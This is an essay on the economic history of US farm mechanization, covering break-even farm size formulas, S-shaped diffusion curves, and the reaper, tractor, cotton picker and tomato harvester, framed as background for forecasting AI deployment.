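# How labor costs and immigration policy set the pace of farm mechanization, and what this implies for forecasts of AI deployment

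## When a working machine is worth buying

Farm mechanization replaced hand and animal work in the United States grain harvest in the nineteenth century, then in plowing and hauling, and after the Second World War in picking cotton and tomatoes grown for canning. Several of the machines worked for years, some for decades, before most farmers used them, and then spread quickly. A California company had a tomato harvester on sale by 1961, and machines picked about half of one percent of the state's crop that year. The share rose to 20 percent in 1965 and 70 percent in 1966, according to The Henry Ford museum's history of the machine, *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

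Once a machine can do a job, the price of labor plausibly determines when farmers start using it. Historians can test this because US immigration policy has at times abruptly changed the supply of farm workers. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question about when employers will use AI systems for work that the systems can already do but people are still hired to do.

A machine is technically feasible when it can do the task in ordinary working conditions, whatever it costs. It is economically feasible for an employer when using it costs that employer less than the labor it replaces, so the same machine can be worth buying on one farm but not on the farm next door. Early steam engines for plowing fell short on both counts because they weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily, and cost more than small farmers could afford. *What steam power and generative AI have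 in common* recounts that engineers built steam engines for plowing in the 1830s, yet more than 25 million horses and mules still worked on American farms in 1920.

### The break-even size

In the 1960s, the economic historian Paul David expressed the cost comparison as a formula in his work on the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. He argued that a reaper paid for itself only on farms above a certain size. A slightly fuller version of his formula covers most harvest machines.

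Take a farmer with A acres of a crop. The machine saves h hours of labor on each acre, so at an hourly wage of w the saving over the whole farm is h·w·A. Against this the farmer has to set a fixed cost of F dollars a year, which is the same however little the machine works. There is also a running cost of v dollars an acre for fuel, repairs and the like. Finally, machines tend to be rougher than hands, and d is the value of the crop lost or damaged on each acre as a result. Buying the machine pays when

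h·w·A > F + v·A + d·A

Moving the per-acre costs to the left and dividing gives the break-even size, the smallest yearly acreage at which the machine pays for itself:

A* = F / (h·w − v − d)

The denominator is the farmer's gain per acre before subtracting the cost of the machine itself. If that gain is zero or less, no farm is big enough to justify buying the machine.

David's own version had only the fixed cost and the wages saved. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, calculates the yearly fixed cost as the purchase price times the sum of the depreciation rate and half the interest rate. The interest rate is halved because the owner has, on average, about half the price tied up in the machine over its life. Pomfret also left out repairs, for lack of data, and accepted that this made his break-even sizes somewhat too low. Heinicke and Grove (2008),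 in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, had better data for the mechanical cotton picker. Their machine costs include fuel, lubricants and repairs, which belong in v, as well as the extra cotton the machine left in the field and the lower grade of what it picked, which belong in d.

Suppose a harvester costs $40,000 and lasts eight years, and interest is 5 percent. F is then (0.125 + 0.025) × $40,000, or $6,000 a year. If the machine saves 40 hours of labor an acre and the wage is $1.25 an hour, the farmer saves $50 an acre in wages. Subtracting $20 in running costs and $10 in crop losses leaves $20 an acre, so the break-even size is $6,000 / $20 = 300 acres.

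If the wage rises by 20 percent, to $1.50, the saving in wages becomes $60 an acre, the gain becomes $30, and the break-even size drops to 200 acres. The break-even size falls by a third because the extra $10 is added to a gain that was only $20. If the wage instead stays at $1.25 but plant breeders produce a tougher variety that the machine does not damage, d is zero, the gain is again $30, and the break-even size is also 200 acres. With both the higher wage and the new variety, it is 150 acres.

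Someone who saw only that 200-acre farms had started buying harvesters could not tell whether wages or plant breeding was responsible, and in practice the two often changed at the same time. According to the University of California, Davis, its researchers developed the tomato harvester alongside a hard tomato that was easy to de-stem. Growers adopted both within a few years of the end of the bracero program, which had supplied them with Mexican guest workers.

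The formula also gives a wage below which the machine saves no farmer money. In the example, this wage is 75 cents an hour, at which the wages saved just cover running costs and spoiled crop. A machine can therefore be a poor purchase for every farmer when it first goes on sale and a good one later, after wages rise, even if its design hasn't changed. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) derives this result for labor-saving equipment in general.

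### Why adoption follows an S-curve

David compared the break-even size, A*, with the average farm. Pomfret compared it with the whole range of farm sizes, which yields a prediction that the share of farms with a machine should equal the share of farms larger than A*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that farm sizes in a district are normally distributed, with an average of 200 acres and a standard deviation of 60 acres. The machine and the crop are the same as at the start of the example, and the wage rises 25 cents at a time.

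| Hourly wage | Break-even size | Farms large enough to buy |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 600 acres | 0% |
| $1.25 | 300 acres | 5% |
| $1.50 | 200 acres | 50% |
| $1.75 | 150 acres | 80% |
| $2.00 | 120 acres | 91% |
| $2.25 | 100 acres | 95% |

The wage goes up by the same amount each time, but the share of farms rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Plotted against time, this is the S-curve typical of diffusion (the spread of a technology among those who could use it). The share rises fastest when the threshold passes through the most common farm sizes. Pomfret found this pattern for the reaper in Ontario, where changes in prices or farm size that had made little difference before suddenly had a large effect. The published version, *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret 1976), reports that the model reproduced the S-shaped path of the reaper's spread between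 1850 and 1870. A burst of buying is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anything dramatic happened just before it.

Other mechanisms can produce the same S-curve. In Stokey's model of hybrid corn, farmers face a one-time cost of learning the new method, and that cost falls as more of their neighbors adopt it. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, obtained an S-curve for the tractor while assuming that farmers could rent as much or as little tractor time as they wanted, which removes the size threshold. Better tractors and rising wages drove adoption in their model, an explanation that other economic historians dispute. Heinicke and Grove, however, found no S-curve in the spread of the cotton picker, whose share of the harvest rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points a year.

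The threshold has also drawn criticism for treating each farm as a closed unit with a fixed acreage, since American farmers often behaved otherwise. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers of reapers, helped by local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services. Pomfret had looked for rented reapers in Ontario and found no evidence of them, so the practice may have varied from place to place. Where farmers did share a reaper, the relevant acreage is the total it cut in a year across all the farms. The short harvest season limits that total, and Pomfret put the capacity of one reaper at around 110 acres a year.

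Farmers could also change their acreage to suit the machine. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, cite a survey of North and South Dakota in which 44 percent of tractor buyers added land, 139 acres on average. They also note that the costs of tractor and horse were usually close, which makes any estimate of the threshold sensitive to small changes in assumed costs. The same is true of the invented harvester, whose break-even size is 240 acres if the running cost is $15 an acre instead of $20, and 400 acres if it is $25. The formula is therefore a good guide to which changes favor the machine, but a much less reliable guide to the year in which a particular farmer should have bought it.

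### How long diffusion takes

To compare the speed of different technologies, researchers use the 10–90 lag, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual users. Many of them fit a logistic curve to the data, in which the share of eventual users at time t is

1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, when half the eventual users have the technology, and b sets how steep the curve is. The curve passes 10 percent (ln 9)/b years before the midpoint and 90 percent the same number of years after it. The lag is therefore 2(ln 9)/b, or about 4.4/b, which is about 15 years when b is 0.3. Grubler (1995) points out in *Time for a Change* that the climb from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about as long as the climb from 10 to 90.

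Fifteen years is a typical time for an innovation to spread. Manuelli and Seshadri cite that figure from Jovanovic and Lach's study of 21 innovations. Grubler collected 265 cases of diffusion in the United States, including social changes as well as machines, and found that the most common range was 15 to 30 years. The average was higher, at about 41 years by Heinicke and Grove's account, because a minority of cases took much longer. Hybrid corn was at the fast end, with lags of 4 to 12 years in Griliches's study. It needed no investment in equipment, which probably helped.

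Harvest machines have had 10–90 lags both above and below the typical figure. The cotton picker's lag was 16 years nationally but only nine in the southeastern states, which started last. The tomato harvester's share of California's processing crop rose from about 1 percent in 1963 to 95 percent in 1968 (de la Peña 2013), so its lag was under five years.

The lag is counted only from 10 percent, so the overall wait can be long even when the lag is short. Work on the tomato harvester began in the 1940s, about two decades before it spread rapidly. Another version of *Time for a Change* cites a survey of several hundred major innovations in which the first practical introduction typically came 15 to 40 years after the invention. These early delays may be getting shorter. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) found that adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries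 fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. But that lag is the delay before a country takes up a technology, which is little guide to how fast use then spreads among its farms or firms.

### Four machines and their dates

The time a machine takes to go from workable to majority use can depend a good deal on how those two terms are defined. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 40 percent of the draft power on American farms in 1930 and 65 percent in 1940. But only 23 percent of farms had a tractor in 1940, because large farms bought first, and the share did not pass half until the early 1950s. The starting date also depends on the task, since the first tractors could plow but could not cultivate between growing rows as the Farmall of 1924 could.

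The cotton picker has several possible starting dates. The Rust brothers produced a picking machine in 1935, but it had many problems, according to Time's *Cotton Milestone*. According to Invention & Technology, International Harvester built a picker in 1943 that stayed in service until 1959. The company began commercial production in 1948. The reaper spread rapidly among American grain farmers over one decade, but there is no exact year in which a majority had one.

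| Machine | First workable machine | Majority use |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 1830s, first patents suitable for commercial production | No exact US date; rapid spread in the 1850s, commonplace in Ontario by the early 1870s |
| Tractor | 1900s for plowing, 1924 for row crops | 1930s by share of draft power, early 1950s by share of farms |
| Cotton picker | 1935 prototype, 1943 field machine, commercial production from 1948 | About 1960 by share of the crop (interpolated) |
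| Tomato harvester | Late 1950s field test, on sale by 1961 | 1966 by share of California's crop |

Economists and historians have given three main explanations for these waits. The first is that labor was cheap, so w had to rise before the machine could pay. The second is that h was too low, and v and d too high, until engineers improved the machines and plant breeders improved the crops. The third is the way farming was organized. Many farms were too small to reach A*, and scarce credit or tenancy terms could stop a farmer from buying a machine that would have paid.

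## The case that labor costs set the pace

According to the labor-cost explanation, farmers put off buying machines that already worked because hired hands and horses did the job for less, and they bought them once labor became expensive enough relative to the machines. This explanation doesn't require farmers to have been ignorant, stubborn or short of credit. It can also be tested. If it is right, adoption should speed up when wages rise relative to the cost of a machine, even if the machine has hardly changed, and it should start earlier where labor is expensive.

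Some evidence supports the prediction that places with higher wages adopt labor-saving machines earlier. Stokey reasons that if countries buy equipment from the same suppliers at similar prices, a labor-saving machine is worth least where wages are lowest. In a study of 20 technologies in 23 developed countries, which Stokey surveys, Comin and Hobijn found that countries with higher incomes per person adopted technologies earlier. Those countries also had better-educated workers and more open trade, so wages may not fully explain the difference.

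### From Hicks to Hayami and Ruttan

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital steers invention toward saving whichever has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), the historian H. J. Habakkuk used a related idea to explain why Americans took up labor-saving methods sooner than the British. Land was plentiful in the United States, so workers had a good alternative to wage work, and employers had to pay more to get them. Pomfret takes this to be the central point in an otherwise confusing "barrage of arguments".

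In *Factor Prices And Technical Change In Agricultural Development*, Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan applied induced innovation to farming by comparing the United States with Japan between 1880 and 1960. American farmers had a lot of land and few workers, and came to rely on machines that let each worker cover more acres. Japanese farmers had little land and many workers, and concentrated on better seed and fertilizer. Figures in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture* are consistent with this. Japanese farm output grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1880 to 1920 while the land in use grew by only 0.6 percent, so most of the growth came from higher yields. Between 1955 and 1965, when the labor used on Japanese farms fell by 2.5 percent a year, output per unit of labor rose by 6 percent a year, almost three times as fast as in the earlier period.

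Hicks, Hayami and Ruttan wrote mainly about which technologies people develop. In his 1966 study of the reaper, Paul David examined the simpler problem of a farmer deciding whether to buy a machine that already exists.

### The reaper in the 1850s

American farmers bought few reapers for about twenty years, then large numbers from the mid-1850s. Cyrus McCormick, the best-known manufacturer, sold 29 in 1843, and his company sold more than 5,000 in 1859 (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). The traditional explanation was the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat. David put more weight on wages, which rose relative to the price of reapers because railroad builders in the Midwest were competing with farmers for workers.

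*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a study of early reaper sales in the eastern states, summarizes David's numbers. At the start of the 1850s, a reaper paid for itself on farms with at least 46 acres of wheat, but the average farm had 25. Over the next four years, that gap shrank from 21 acres to 5. David put the later break-even size at about 35 acres, which implies that the average farm's wheat had grown to about 30 acres. The lower break-even size therefore closed about 11 acres of the gap, and the increase in wheat acreage closed the other 5.

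David's formula contains only the yearly cost of the machine and the wages it saves, so the break-even acreage falls in proportion as wages rise relative to the price of a reaper. A fall from 46 acres to 35 requires a relative rise of about 30 percent. In this account, high wheat prices encouraged farmers to grow more. David assumed that manufacturers could supply extra reapers more easily than the countryside could supply extra harvest workers, so growing more wheat raised wages relative to reaper prices.

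### Shared and hired reapers

David assumed that each farmer bought a reaper alone and used it on one farm. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead 1975) checked this against McCormick's sales ledgers. In a random sample, joint buyers accounted for 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859, excluding sales in which the second person only guaranteed the loan. Some agents in Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa made nearly 40 percent of their sales to joint buyers.

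Other farmers bought a reaper on their own and cut their neighbors' grain for a fee. McCormick advertised in 1849 that many owners had earned back the price in a single year this way. In 1861 a customer of Manny, a rival manufacturer, reported using one machine on about fifteen other farms. Manufacturers had a reason to exaggerate, but farmers' diaries also record sharing, and Midwestern farmers could hire a reaper for 50 to 75 cents an acre in 1852.

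Hiring changes the arithmetic less than one might expect. Let r be the hire rate per acre. As before, h is the hours of labor saved per acre, w the wage, d the crop loss per acre, v the running cost per acre and F the yearly fixed cost. A farmer of any size gains by hiring a reaper if h·w − d is greater than r. The owner needs a rate that covers the running cost plus each acre's share of the fixed cost, so r must be at least v + F/N, where N is the number of acres the machine cuts in a season on all farms together. Both sides can gain only if

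N > F / (h·w − v − d)

The right-hand side is the same break-even size as before, so a higher wage still lowers it.

But sharing does weaken David's explanation of the timing. Two average farms with 25 acres of wheat each could have passed the 46-acre mark together before wages rose, so something else must have stopped most of them from sharing. Sharing may have been hard to arrange, since neighbors' grain tends to ripen at the same time. Olmstead attributed much of the delay to the machine itself, which he thought had improved greatly since the 1830s.

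Olmstead also questioned the figures behind the 46 acres. According to contemporary sources, a reaper lasted five years, and Manny's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29 percent. Even at 6 percent interest, a machine that lasts five years costs about three-quarters more per year than one that lasts ten, and the break-even size rises by the same proportion. Larger grain acreages may also have been partly a result of reaper adoption, because farmers who had a reaper could safely plant more. According to Rhodes, Olmstead still agreed that farm sizes and the relative prices of labor and machines were important. David's argument therefore still explains which way wages pushed farmers, but his break-even acreages are too uncertain to date the boom.

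Economists also dispute how much labor costs drove adoption. Pomfret ranked improvements in the reaper's design as the main cause of its spread in Ontario, followed by larger grain acreages and then by changes in wages and machine prices. Pomfret argued that David reached the opposite ranking because David compared the break-even farm size only with the average farm.

### The Civil War boom

The American Civil War looks like a good test of the labor-cost explanation, because the Union army took many young men off northern farms. Historians long held that the resulting shortage raised wages and caused a boom in farm machinery. By one set of estimates, sales of reapers and mowers rose from a little under 125,000 in the five years before the war to about 250,000 from 1861 to 1865.

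Olmstead points out in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture* that if farmers' demand had driven the boom, machine prices should have risen. But McCormick charged prewar prices until 1864 and then added only about 15 percent, even though the company was paying more than twice as much for lumber and almost three times as much for pig iron and coal. It also isn't clear that farm labor became unusually expensive. The economist Wesley Mitchell tentatively estimated that farm wages rose by 50 to 60 percent during the war, less than the cost of living did.

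These facts suggest that changes among the manufacturers, such as better production methods and stronger competition, did much to cause the boom. Wages could still have mattered, because the break-even size depends on wages relative to the price of the machine, not on the cost of living. By Mitchell's figures, farm wages rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to the price of a McCormick reaper, at least as much as in David's account of the 1850s. Farmers had a similar incentive to buy in both decades, but in the 1860s much of that incentive came from manufacturers holding their prices down.

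Reapers needed horses, and the army was using those up too. Olmstead calculates that the loyal states ended the war with 21 percent fewer horses and mules than if the numbers had kept growing as they did in the 1850s. The higher price of horses must have offset some of the incentive that higher wages gave farmers to mechanize.

### A tractor model without obstacles

The strongest quantitative case for labor costs concerns the tractor. Its inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, yet farmers bought tractors much faster in the later decades. Manuelli and Seshadri argued in 2014 that farmers in the 1920s and early 1930s had not been slow to buy tractors, disputing studies that had concluded otherwise by calculating how large a farm had to be for a tractor to break even.

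The case starts with the timing of changes in tractor prices and farm wages. Adjusted for quality, the price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed very little afterward. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, barely moved in the two decades before 1930, then halved in four years and doubled during the 1940s. Tractor adoption sped up after 1940, well after tractor prices had fallen but while wages were rising.

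To test whether this could explain the whole path, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of a representative farmer who chooses each year how much tractor power, horse power, other labor and land to use. The model assumes that farmers can rent all of these freely. This fits Olmstead's evidence on shared reapers, and contract work with tractors was also common. Wages, interest rates, running costs and the prices of tractors, horses and crops come from historical data. Only the price of land adjusts, so that farmers use all available land.

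Tractors improved greatly between 1920 and 1955, so the model also includes a measure of quality. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated it from 1,345 observations of the prices and specifications of tractors sold in those years. Buyers paid more for horsepower and weight, for example, and rubber tires added about 18 percent to the price. The quality index more than doubled over the period, while the average tractor's price rose only modestly.

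In the model, the expectation of better tractors delays adoption a little. The rent on a tractor has to cover the value it loses during the year. If people expect next year's tractors to be better value, this year's tractors lose value faster and cost more to rent.

The model combines tractor power, T, with horse power, H, to give total power, Z:

Z = [a·T^(−ρ) + (1 − a)·H^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on tractors, and 1/(1 + ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of tractor power to horse power when their relative cost changes by 1 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated ρ at about −0.82, which gives a high elasticity of 5.46. If horse power becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to tractor power, that ratio rises by about two-thirds.

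Tractor power and horse power both require labor, so wages affect the choice between them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 1.7 between tractors and labor but only 1.1 between horses and labor. When wages rise, farmers can save on drivers by using more tractor capacity per worker, but they have less scope to do this with horses. Horse power also took more labor to begin with, so higher wages make it more expensive relative to tractor power.

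### What the model explains

The model closely follows the number of tractors on American farms from 1910 to 1960, including the slow start and the later acceleration. Part of this fit is built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's values to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity each year to match farm output. The years in between are a fairer test, as are two series that they did not try to match in those years. The correlation between the model and the data is 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices. The model does less well with horses, because it shows their numbers falling faster after 1940 than they actually did.

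Manuelli and Seshadri then held one input at a time at its 1910 level to see how far the predicted number of tractors would fall short.

| Held at its 1910 level | Effect on the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Wages | About 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality | Far too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940 |
| Horse prices | Hardly any change |

Without any rise in wages, the model would still have produced about 70 percent of the tractors in use in the late 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri describe the rise in wages as more important than the improvement in tractors, but these experiments give little support to that ranking, because removing the improvement in quality appears to reduce the number of tractors more. Wages may better explain why adoption accelerated when it did, since they began rising sharply around 1940, while quality improved over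 several decades. But the timing is also open to another explanation, because Manuelli and Seshadri's estimates show that tractors became unusually cheap for their quality in the 1940s before returning to trend in the 1950s.

The result also depends on how easily farmers could replace horses with tractors. When Manuelli and Seshadri set all the elasticities to 1, the model predicted far too few tractors. Higher wages have a large effect on adoption only when the machine is a close substitute for the older method.

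Two cases suggest that the same forces operated outside farming. An American company built the country's first diesel locomotive in 1924, but railroads did not adopt diesels widely until the 1940s and 1950s, after the locomotives had improved and wages had risen. Diesels needed less labor than steam engines. Banks in India adopted cash machines quickly, largely because the machines' price fell relative to wages, according to a preliminary analysis. Neither case is backed by a test as detailed as the one for tractors.

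### Whether wages were a cause or a result

Manuelli and Seshadri treat farm wages as given, although tractors reduced the demand for farm workers and so may have affected wages. The reduction was probably large, since by their figures the hours worked on American farms fell by 76 percent between 1930 and 1970, partly because of tractors.

But by reducing demand for workers, tractors should have pushed wages down, and farm wages doubled in the 1940s. That rise must have had mainly other causes, most plausibly military service and well-paid jobs in wartime industry. Without tractors, wages would probably have risen even more. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the exact size of the effect that Manuelli and Seshadri found, but not a reason to think that tractors caused the rise in wages they use to explain tractor adoption.

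Manuelli and Seshadri also checked their estimates by using urban wages as an instrument for farm wages. They relied only on the changes in farm wages that urban wages could predict, reasoning that tractors had little influence on pay in the cities. The results were very similar. The check has a weakness, because they also conclude that machines pushed many people off the land and into the cities, where they could have affected urban wages. It also applies only to the estimated elasticities, since the model's simulation of 1910 to 1960 still uses farm wages as recorded.

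### Whether American prices fit the theory

In *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode (1993) raised a broader objection. If Hayami and Ruttan were right, farmers and inventors in different parts of the country should have responded to local differences in the prices of land and labor. Olmstead and Rhode looked for this pattern in state and regional data from 1880 to 1980 and did not find it. They concluded that many standard generalizations about American agricultural development needed revision.

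The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey considers the theory wrong in principle as well. In an open letter to Olmstead and Rhode, McCloskey writes that "a dollar saved is a dollar saved", so an inventor has the same reason to cut a farmer's costs by a dollar whether it would have gone on wages or on land. McCloskey also notes that Americans took up labor-intensive crops such as cotton and tobacco, and that new plant varieties and other biological innovations saved a great deal of land. A country that was simply economizing on scarce labor would have done less of both.

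Defenders of induced innovation have replied with different statistical methods. In *Induced Innovation in United States Agriculture, 1880–1990*, Thirtle, Schimmelpfennig and Townsend (2002) used a model that separates changes in the available methods from farmers' switching between existing methods when prices change. They found that changes in relative prices and in research spending preceded, and helped to predict, changes in which inputs new technology saved. This supports Hayami and Ruttan, although one series can help to predict another without causing it. Thirtle and colleagues also describe induced innovation as only one of the factors involved.

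The dispute matters less for David's argument and the tractor model, because both are about farmers choosing among machines that already existed. McCloskey's point about dollars helps explain that choice, since the same labor-saving machine saves a farmer more dollars when wages are higher. But an inventor can't tell from higher wages whether the next labor-saving machine will be cheap or easy to build.

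## The case that machines and crops were not ready

A machine that works in a demonstration may still be useless on most farms. Some economic historians argue that much of the apparent delay in farm mechanization was time that engineers and plant breeders needed to improve machines and crops, so that the machines saved more hours of work, cost less to run and spoiled less of the crop. If they are right, adoption should speed up after the machine or the plant improves, even when wages are flat, and it should start on the farms that the machine suits best.

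### A tractor for row crops

Farmers plow a bare field before planting, but they cultivate while the crop is growing, dragging blades between the rows to kill weeds. A tractor used for cultivating therefore has to straddle the plants. The Fordson, a small tractor Ford introduced in 1917, sat too low to do this, yet it made up about three-quarters of American tractor sales in the early 1920s.

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) explains why such a tractor was a poor purchase for a corn farmer. A 1922 study found that it could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops such as corn. A corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought one could therefore sell one or two horses at most, and had to feed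 the rest all year. Another observer reported in 1922 that only about 6 percent of farms in the six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

International Harvester, a farm-equipment company, was working on a tractor for all field operations by 1919. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding it, and the project continued only because the company's president had set aside special funds. The company built 214 prototypes of the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall stood high above the ground, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit their rows. It was also among the first tractors with a power take-off, a rotating shaft that drives towed equipment.

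Smaller improvements made tractors cheaper to run and useful for more jobs. The agricultural engineer Roy Bainer told Olmstead and Rhode that before better air filters, his tractors lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Rubber tires, which Allis-Chalmers introduced on its new models in 1932, increased pulling efficiency by as much as 50 percent in some uses and let farmers drive between scattered fields. By 1938, they were on 95 percent of new American tractors.

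According to Olmstead and Rhode, general-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. Gross used serial numbers to count the output of four large manufacturers and dates the change a little earlier. General-purpose models made up more than 85 percent of those companies' production from 1933 to 1940.

### Where each kind of tractor spread

If the older design held corn farmers back, tractors should have spread first in wheat country, and in corn country only after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census data from about 1,000 counties in twelve Midwestern states. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat. A county with half its farmland in wheat gained about 20 points more than a county with none. The amount of corn made no difference.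 Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up.

The pattern held when Gross accounted for other differences between the counties, including farm size, spending on labor, the number of horses, mortgage rates, distance from dealers and New Deal aid. The 1940 census also recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, which was much more likely to have been built before 1930 in wheat counties and after 1935 in corn counties. Mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor, also appeared in the 1930s, but they can't explain much of the change, because only about 10 percent of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when 55 percent had a tractor.

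Wages alone don't easily explain these results. Farm wages halved in the early 1930s, but corn farmers gained on wheat farmers over the decade. The Depression slowed tractor buying in every region, and the number of tractors began to climb quickly again only in the late 1930s. Incomes and wages therefore probably affected the pace of adoption, but they don't explain why corn farmers were catching up.

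Gross estimates that if corn counties had kept up with wheat counties in adopting tractors, 32 percent of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930 instead of about 26 percent. The extra tractors would have saved a large amount of work, 111 million hours a year, or about 10 percent of the region's hired farm labor. But about two-thirds of Midwestern farms would still have had no tractor. The lack of a row-crop tractor therefore explains why corn farmers lagged behind wheat farmers much better than it explains why most farmers in both groups still used horses.

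By the 1940s the tractor's design had largely settled, and adoption rose fastest in counties that grew little wheat or corn. Gross thinks wartime labor shortages and a fall of about 20 percent in the farm population were the likely reasons, but did not have the county data to test this. Gross distinguishes a technology's scope, the range of jobs it can do, from its scale, the share of potential users who have adopted it. In this account, engineering determines when a group of farmers can start using a machine, and labor costs are one of several influences on how quickly they then buy it.

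### Why the general-purpose tractor came late

Corn was a huge market, so it is odd that manufacturers took so long to build a tractor for it. Gross offers a model of their incentives. The share of farmers in sector a who buy a tractor rises with

(z_g + z_a) · T_a

Here z_g is the tractor's general quality, z_a is its quality for that sector's work, and T_a is the quality of the equipment it pulls there. Because the terms multiply, no tractors sell in a sector where T_a is zero, however good the tractors are.

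Wheat farmers already had plows and harvesting machines that a tractor could pull, so improving a tractor for wheat brought in sales immediately. General improvements cost more to develop, and in the model a manufacturer turns to them only after the easier gains in wheat have run out. Other inventors then have a reason to build corn equipment for the improved tractor, which makes it worthwhile to improve the tractor for corn as well.

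The manufacturer also tends to spend too little on general improvements, because other companies earn part of the return by selling new equipment to go with the tractor. This fits the history fairly well. Ford left the equipment to other companies and had no general-purpose project. International Harvester sold both tractors and equipment, and it had a general-purpose project but nearly canceled it.

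### Cotton plants and cotton pickers

Cotton was harder to mechanize than wheat because the bolls, the pods that hold the fiber, open over two or three months on a leafy, branching plant. Inventors patented picking machines as early as 1850, and Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents over the next hundred years. The two main designs were pickers, which pull the fiber out of open bolls with rotating spindles, and strippers, which tear off the whole boll.

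International Harvester was field-testing cotton pickers by 1922. The spindles clogged with plant sap, dirt and fiber, which had to be removed with pocket knives and a lot of water, according to Hagen, a company engineer quoted in Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*. In 1928 the inventor John Rust filed for a patent on a picker with moistened spindles, and Hagen found that spraying more water on the company's own spindles kept them clean. Rust and his brother then tested their machine in a backyard on ten cotton stalks fixed to a plank, where it picked 97 of the 100 tufts, according to Invention & Technology's *Cotton Picker*. The test did not include the weeds or tangled rows of a cotton field.

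The cotton plant itself was a large part of the problem. The Texas Agricultural Experiment Station began testing a stripper in 1927. Its *Mechanical Harvesting of Cotton as Affected by Varietal Characteristics and Other Factors* (1939) suggested that many well-designed machines had failed because their inventors treated all cotton as the same. At College Station, in the wetter part of the state, the stripper gathered 85 to 89 percent of the crop from four varieties with many branches and dense leaves, and 92 to 97 percent from the better varieties. Long branches overlapped between the rows, and the machine had to squeeze them into a gap a few inches wide.

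The researchers wanted a plant with few leaves and fruiting branches of 8 to 10 inches. They wanted each boll on its own stem, which would snap when the machine pulled it but hold when the plant shook. They planted several hundred selections and crosses each year to find such a plant. The highest-scoring variety, Kinsler's Cluster, was too brittle to use. The researchers also had not solved the problem of green leaves, which the machine collected with the cotton and which could make the cotton heat up in storage.

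Planters had to change several other steps. Time described a 28-acre field in Mississippi that in 1944 produced the first commercial cotton crop grown entirely by machine. The planters removed the fuzz from the seeds so that a machine could sow them singly, burned off weeds with a flamethrower, and dropped a chemical dust from a plane to make the leaves fall before picking. Machine-picked cotton was of a poorer grade than hand-picked cotton, but the savings on labor more than made up for it.

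Ten years later, researchers at the Mississippi Agricultural Experiment Station were still working on field layout, drainage, seedbeds, weeds, insects and leaf removal (*Factors Affecting the Efficiency of Mechanical Cotton Pickers in the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta*, 1954). Weeds were a particular problem in the humid South, where farmers had no satisfactory way to control them without hand labor until the 1960s. Cotton gins, which separate the fiber from the seeds, also needed new equipment because machine-picked cotton contained more moisture and debris. A farmer who depended on a local gin could do little about that alone. Congress had responded in 1946 by funding a project to adapt every stage of cotton growing to the machine.

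Higher yields also encouraged growers to switch to machines. Growers paid hand pickers by weight, so a heavier crop cost more to pick by hand, but a machine had to cover the same acre whether the crop was heavy or light. In the break-even formula, h rises with the yield while v changes much less. American growers harvested 273 pounds of fiber an acre in the late 1940s and 475 pounds in the early 1960s. Heinicke and Grove consider this increase one of the main reasons the picker spread faster than anyone had predicted. Machines harvested 8 percent of the crop in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964.

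### A tomato for the harvester

Workers who pick tomatoes by hand can go through a field several times and leave the green ones to ripen. A mechanical harvester can go through only once because, as de la Peña describes it, the machine pulls whole plants out of the ground and puts them through blades, shakers and conveyor belts. If only half the fruit is ripe that day, the grower loses the other half. The shaking would also ruin soft fruit.

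Invention & Technology's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester* credits Jack Hanna, a plant scientist at the University of California, Davis, with recognizing in 1942 that a machine would need tough tomatoes that ripened together. Hanna began working with the engineer Coby Lorenzen in 1949. Hanna needed to know what the machine would do to a tomato, and Lorenzen needed a tomato that a machine could harvest. Many of their attempts failed, according to UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters*. An engineer and a horticulturist at Michigan State University began a similar project in 1957.

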